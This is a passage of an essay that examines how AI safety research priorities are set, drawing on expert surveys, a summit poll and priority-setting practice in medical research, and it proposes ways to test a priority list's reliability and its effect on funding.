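A promise score doesn't measure value per dollar. Two areas would both get a 5 from people who strongly agree that they would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, even if one would save a thousand lives and the other would prevent human extinction. One promise score can be at most 25 times another, while the average researcher in Sempere's first study thought the best work was worth about 40 million times as much as the worst.

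The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary, and numbering the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would change the survey's ranking. Research on how language models reason ranked 12th, with averages of 5 and 3.5, and research on evaluation methods ranked 14th, with 4.14 and 4.2. On the 0-to-4 scale, their scores would be 10.0 and about 10.1, so evaluation methods would move ahead. Dollar values don't have this problem, because zero dollars means no value.

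The two statements also can't be combined to estimate value per dollar, because one is about solving the whole problem and the other is about making some progress with $10 million. A funder would need to know what share of the problem the money would solve. Suppose solving one area is worth $500 million and $10 million would get 4% of the way there. If partial progress has proportional value, the grant returns $2 per dollar. If another area is worth $50 million and the same grant would get 10% of the way, it returns 50 cents per dollar, even though respondents might reasonably give the second area a higher tractability score.

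Most of the people invited to take the survey had written papers that O'Brien and colleagues used as examples of the 105 areas. Researchers therefore tended to rate their own fields, and different people rated different areas. A high score could mean that an area is promising or that the people in it are enthusiastic. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this bias would be spread evenly if everyone rated their own specialities, but they couldn't check because the responses were anonymous.

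The two lists do agree about confidential computing. The survey's respondents gave it 4.57 for importance but only 3.43 for tractability, and Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth on importance but gave it the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 published areas. Experts may be fairly good at recognising important work that a small grant can't finish. But the field is small and the lists aren't fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, co-wrote one of the papers and gave feedback on the other.

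### How invitations shape a list

A February 2026 poll shows how much a result can depend on who takes part. Before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, the organisers asked attendees which work should get more or fewer of the field's resources. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into preventing takeovers by AI systems themselves.

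One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had then recommended essays by prominent members of the same group that argued for more work on human takeovers. The critic argued that agreement among the field's leaders therefore meant little, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them, but accepted that the effect was real.

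Another critic said the guest list might have underrepresented several schools of thought, including academic machine learning and the movement to pause AI development. The critic suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest opponents of the consensus. That would be a good test for Pomeranz's guest list too, since moderate members may agree with everyone else about most things.

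Attendees' answers to the poll also varied with their AI timelines. Those who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI takeovers, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Inviting more people with short timelines could therefore have reversed the poll's average result.

A ranking by value for money can reverse in the same way. In this invented example, two groups of attendees disagree about Outcome A, which costs $2 million, and Outcome B, which costs $20 million.

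| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Each member of group 1 | $3 million | $50 million |
| Each member of group 2 | $9 million | $10 million |

If the organisers invite 45 people from group 1 and 5 from group 2, A returns $1.80 per dollar and B returns $2.30. If they invite 25 from each, A returns $3 and B returns $1.50.

Many medical researchers set priorities with the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. Experts propose research ideas, and a group of experts then scores them on several criteria. *Setting research priorities to reduce global mortality from preterm birth* used answerability, effectiveness, deliverability, the possible reduction in deaths, and the effect on equity. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, a history by one of the method's developers, reports that rankings usually stop changing significantly once 45 to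 55 experts have scored the ideas. Inviting more people of the same kind beyond that probably wouldn't help.

By that standard, the 14 people at the AI security workshop were too few, and a conference with 50 attendees would be about large enough. But the simulations behind the finding drew their extra experts from the same exercises, so they can't show what would have happened if the organisers had invited a different kind of expert. In medicine, the choices of researchers and funders can differ markedly from those of patients and the people who treat them, according to *Overarching Priorities for Health and Care Research in the United Kingdom*.

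Someone in bpomo's thread asked whether the Singapore AI safety priorities, an international list, already covered what Pomeranz cared about. Pomeranz had only skimmed the list but thought it hardly did. Most of its seven areas, which include child safety and mental health, seemed to have little to do with existential risk, and Pomeranz found the proposals too broad. Pomeranz blamed a low bar for participation for these problems and wanted people who were more serious about existential risk and more open to argument.

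A narrow guest list makes sense if the aim is to advise funders who already share that concern. It would give other funders little reason to adopt it, because the organisers would have chosen the guests for having it. The organisers could help both kinds of funder by publishing separate results for guests with different views of the danger. A funder could then weight the groups' results as it saw fit.

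### Whether lists change what researchers do

Pomeranz expects the list to give researchers direction, but experience with priority lists in medicine suggests that it may not. The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten most important research questions about a condition. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (2020), Staley, Crowe and colleagues interviewed 20 people who knew about 25 of these lists. None of them reported researchers changing their plans to take up a priority or dropping an interest because it wasn't on a list. Researchers tended to use the lists to strengthen the case for studies they already planned.

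The evidence is limited, because only three interviewees were researchers who had worked with a list without helping to make it. Some researchers also said that a list had given them the confidence to keep applying for a grant. Still, AI safety researchers might behave similarly. An interpretability researcher could add a sentence about Outcome A to a grant application and continue the same work.

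Some interviewees worried that researchers would claim that a favourite idea fit a broad priority. Almost any project could be said to help with "scalable oversight", for example. Pomeranz's more specific outcomes would make this harder, because a team that promised to reproduce 20 named papers would have to do so.

Lists had more influence when somebody took responsibility for them. Some charities paid for studies on their own priorities or invited proposals on them. One eczema list had a patients' society behind it, while a list for cellulitis, a skin infection, had no such organisation and lost momentum. Funding was not always enough. Some calls for proposals drew few good responses because researchers lacked the skills or interest. One funder did not consult the people who had made the list and wrote a call so badly that nobody could design a study to answer it.

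*Approaches, tools and methods used for setting priorities in health research* summarises a review of 91 priority-setting exercises in poorer countries, which found that many had no plan for turning priorities into research projects.

Funders may also want different things from the experts who write the lists. In 2009 the World Health Organization showed funders the top ten research priorities for each of five causes of child death, which together made up the top 5% of the ideas researchers had submitted. Sixteen representatives of funding agencies then divided a hypothetical $100 among the priorities according to how likely their agencies were to fund them. According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, the average amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, and the funders' views often differed from the researchers'. Pomeranz's plan to invite funders would reveal such differences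 early, but the James Lind Alliance interviews suggest that attendance alone doesn't commit a funder to anything.

The most detailed comparison of a priority list with later spending comes from children's cancer research. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (2026), Bish, Gibson and colleagues matched 452 British studies, worth almost £113 million, to a list of 23 priorities. Studies that addressed the top priority, finding effective and kinder treatments, received £94.2 million. Five priorities received nothing, including a better experience in hospital, which children themselves had ranked first.

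This comparison shows where the gaps are, but not whether the list changed anything. Every study matched at least one priority, and 365 matched the first, which is broad enough to cover most cancer research. Funders could have ignored the list and still appeared to follow it. The comparison also had no figures for spending before the list, and it included grants from January 2020, when the survey to collect ideas for the list was only starting. Narrow outcomes would make such a comparison more informative for AI safety, because most grants would match none of them.

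*Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* describes another list, which a network of researchers drew up in 2015 from its own members' questions. Ten years later, the network's studies had addressed most of the priorities. The network had the skills and organisation to do the work, which is an advantage of having researchers write the list. But the members might have done much of the same research without the list. The researchers also consulted no patients or families when they wrote it, and they acknowledged that members may have promoted their own research.

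Hilbert's problems, which Pomeranz took as a model, are hard to judge for the same reason. Max Dehn solved one of them within about a year, and mathematicians worked on others for decades. But the Riemann hypothesis was already 41 years old when Hilbert included it, and mathematicians would surely have kept working on it without his list. Hilbert also had no budget to divide, so the list offers no evidence about ranking by cost.

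One of Hilbert's problems does hold a lesson for Outcome B. It asked for a procedure that could tell whether a given equation of a certain kind has a solution in whole numbers, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Pomeranz's organisers should give credit for strong evidence that an outcome is impossible, since that evidence would save funders from paying for further attempts.

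### Lost exploration

Pomeranz responds to the worry that a priority list would discourage new ideas by arguing that people who already ignore the field's priorities will keep ignoring them. The James Lind Alliance interviews support this, since nobody reported a researcher dropping an interest because of a list. But the same evidence weakens the case for holding the conference, because a list won't give the field much direction if it doesn't change what researchers work on.

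A list could have more influence if funders used it, because researchers who would ignore a published list still need grants. That would also put exploration at greater risk. However, none of the charities that Staley and colleagues interviewed funded only the priorities on their lists, and in open competitions the list was one consideration among several. One person who had led work on a list pointed out that patients and clinicians would never suggest some basic scientific questions that could turn out to be crucial. AI safety has the same problem if a new line of research doesn't yet have anyone to argue for it at a conference.

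The choice of deadline can also push a list towards familiar work. Most of the first 50 CHNRI exercises had ten-year horizons, and those on well-understood problems tended to favour better delivery of existing treatments. Exercises with horizons of 20 to 30 years gave more weight to discovery. In *Setting research priorities to improve global newborn health and prevent stillbirths*, which covered 2013 to 2025, nine of the top ten priorities concerned better delivery of known methods. That may have been the right choice for saving newborns quickly. But a list tied to Coefficient's 2026–2028 budget would have an even shorter horizon, and an outcome that needs five years of basic research could rank low just because the research couldn't be finished in time.

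The organisers could ask attendees to bid on some outcomes with later deadlines. Funders could also decide, before seeing the list, how much money to reserve for projects that aren't on it. Reserving 30%, for example, would let them use the list without requiring every funded project to be on it. The right share is a matter of judgement, but choosing it in advance would keep funders from gradually spending the whole budget on listed projects.

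### How to test a list

Organisers could test fairly cheaply whether a ranking depends on who happens to attend. They could invite 100 people, pair those with similar views and jobs, and randomly assign one member of each pair to each of two panels. The panels would value the same 40 outcomes without contact with each other, and the organisers would use the same cost forecasts for both. Two top tens chosen at random from the 40 outcomes would share 2.5 on average. If the panels' top tens shared eight, readers could take the ranking fairly seriously. If they shared only four, the organisers should publish a few broad groups instead of numbered ranks.

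Panels matched in this way would share any bias in the guest list. A third panel, with guests chosen by people outside the organisers' circle, would test for that bias. If the first two panels agreed but the third did not, the ranking would depend on which part of the field the panellists came from.

The organisers should also ask the same people again after six months, without showing them their earlier answers. Priority lists can change a lot between rounds. In 2004, Bjørn Lomborg's Copenhagen Consensus project asked eight economists how to spend a hypothetical $50 billion on the world's problems, and they ranked fighting HIV and AIDS first. In 2008, a second panel ranked vitamin and mineral supplements for children first and HIV prevention much lower. The proposals, the budget and some of the economists were also different, so it is hard to say why the ranking changed.

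Repeating Pomeranz's exercise with the same outcomes and people could avoid this confusion. Someone who hadn't taken part could then mark the outcomes affected by new research or events. If the other outcomes moved just as much, most of the movement would be noise.

The second round could also test the question format. *Shifting research priorities in maternal and child health in the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey in India whose respondents both rated and ranked research topics. The two methods agreed in most fields but not in infectious diseases, where many respondents rated research on diarrhoea as extremely important, but screening and treatment for tuberculosis ranked first.

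A reliable list might still have no effect on funding. To measure its effect, the organisers could pair the 40 outcomes by neighbouring rank and toss a coin to decide which of each pair to publish in the first year. Two people who didn't know which outcomes had been published would then match new grants to all 40. Bish and colleagues had a second person independently check a fifth of their matches, and the two agreed 88% of the time.

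Suppose the 20 published outcomes receive $12 million and the 20 unpublished ones receive $9 million. The list may have brought $3 million of new money to the published outcomes, or it may have moved $1.5 million to them from the unpublished ones, which would produce the same gap without increasing the total. To distinguish these cases, the organisers could ask funders before the conference to write down privately how much they expect to spend on each outcome. They should also count grants as well as dollars, because one large grant could account for the whole difference.

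Keeping half the list secret would be difficult because the attendees, some of them funders, would know the outcomes. Leaks would make the list's effect look smaller than it was. Withholding good outcomes for a year would also do some harm, so the organisers might publish the top few and run the experiment on the rest.

Funders would also have to publish enough detail about their grants. *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* notes that large health funders in Britain, Canada and the United States don't appear to report what share of their research money goes to patients' priorities. Some charities in the James Lind Alliance interviews solved this by adding a tick-box to their application forms. AI safety funders could do the same, with an independent check so that applicants couldn't claim a connection to a priority too easily.

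Even if funders follow the list, it may lead them to worse projects. To check this, a later panel could compare grants that followed the list with the projects funders had planned to support instead, without knowing which were which. Suppose the conference costs $1 million, including attendees' time, and redirects $10 million. To cover that cost, the new grants would have to return at least 10 cents more per dollar than the projects they replaced. If the list redirected only $1 million, they would have to return at least $1 more per dollar.
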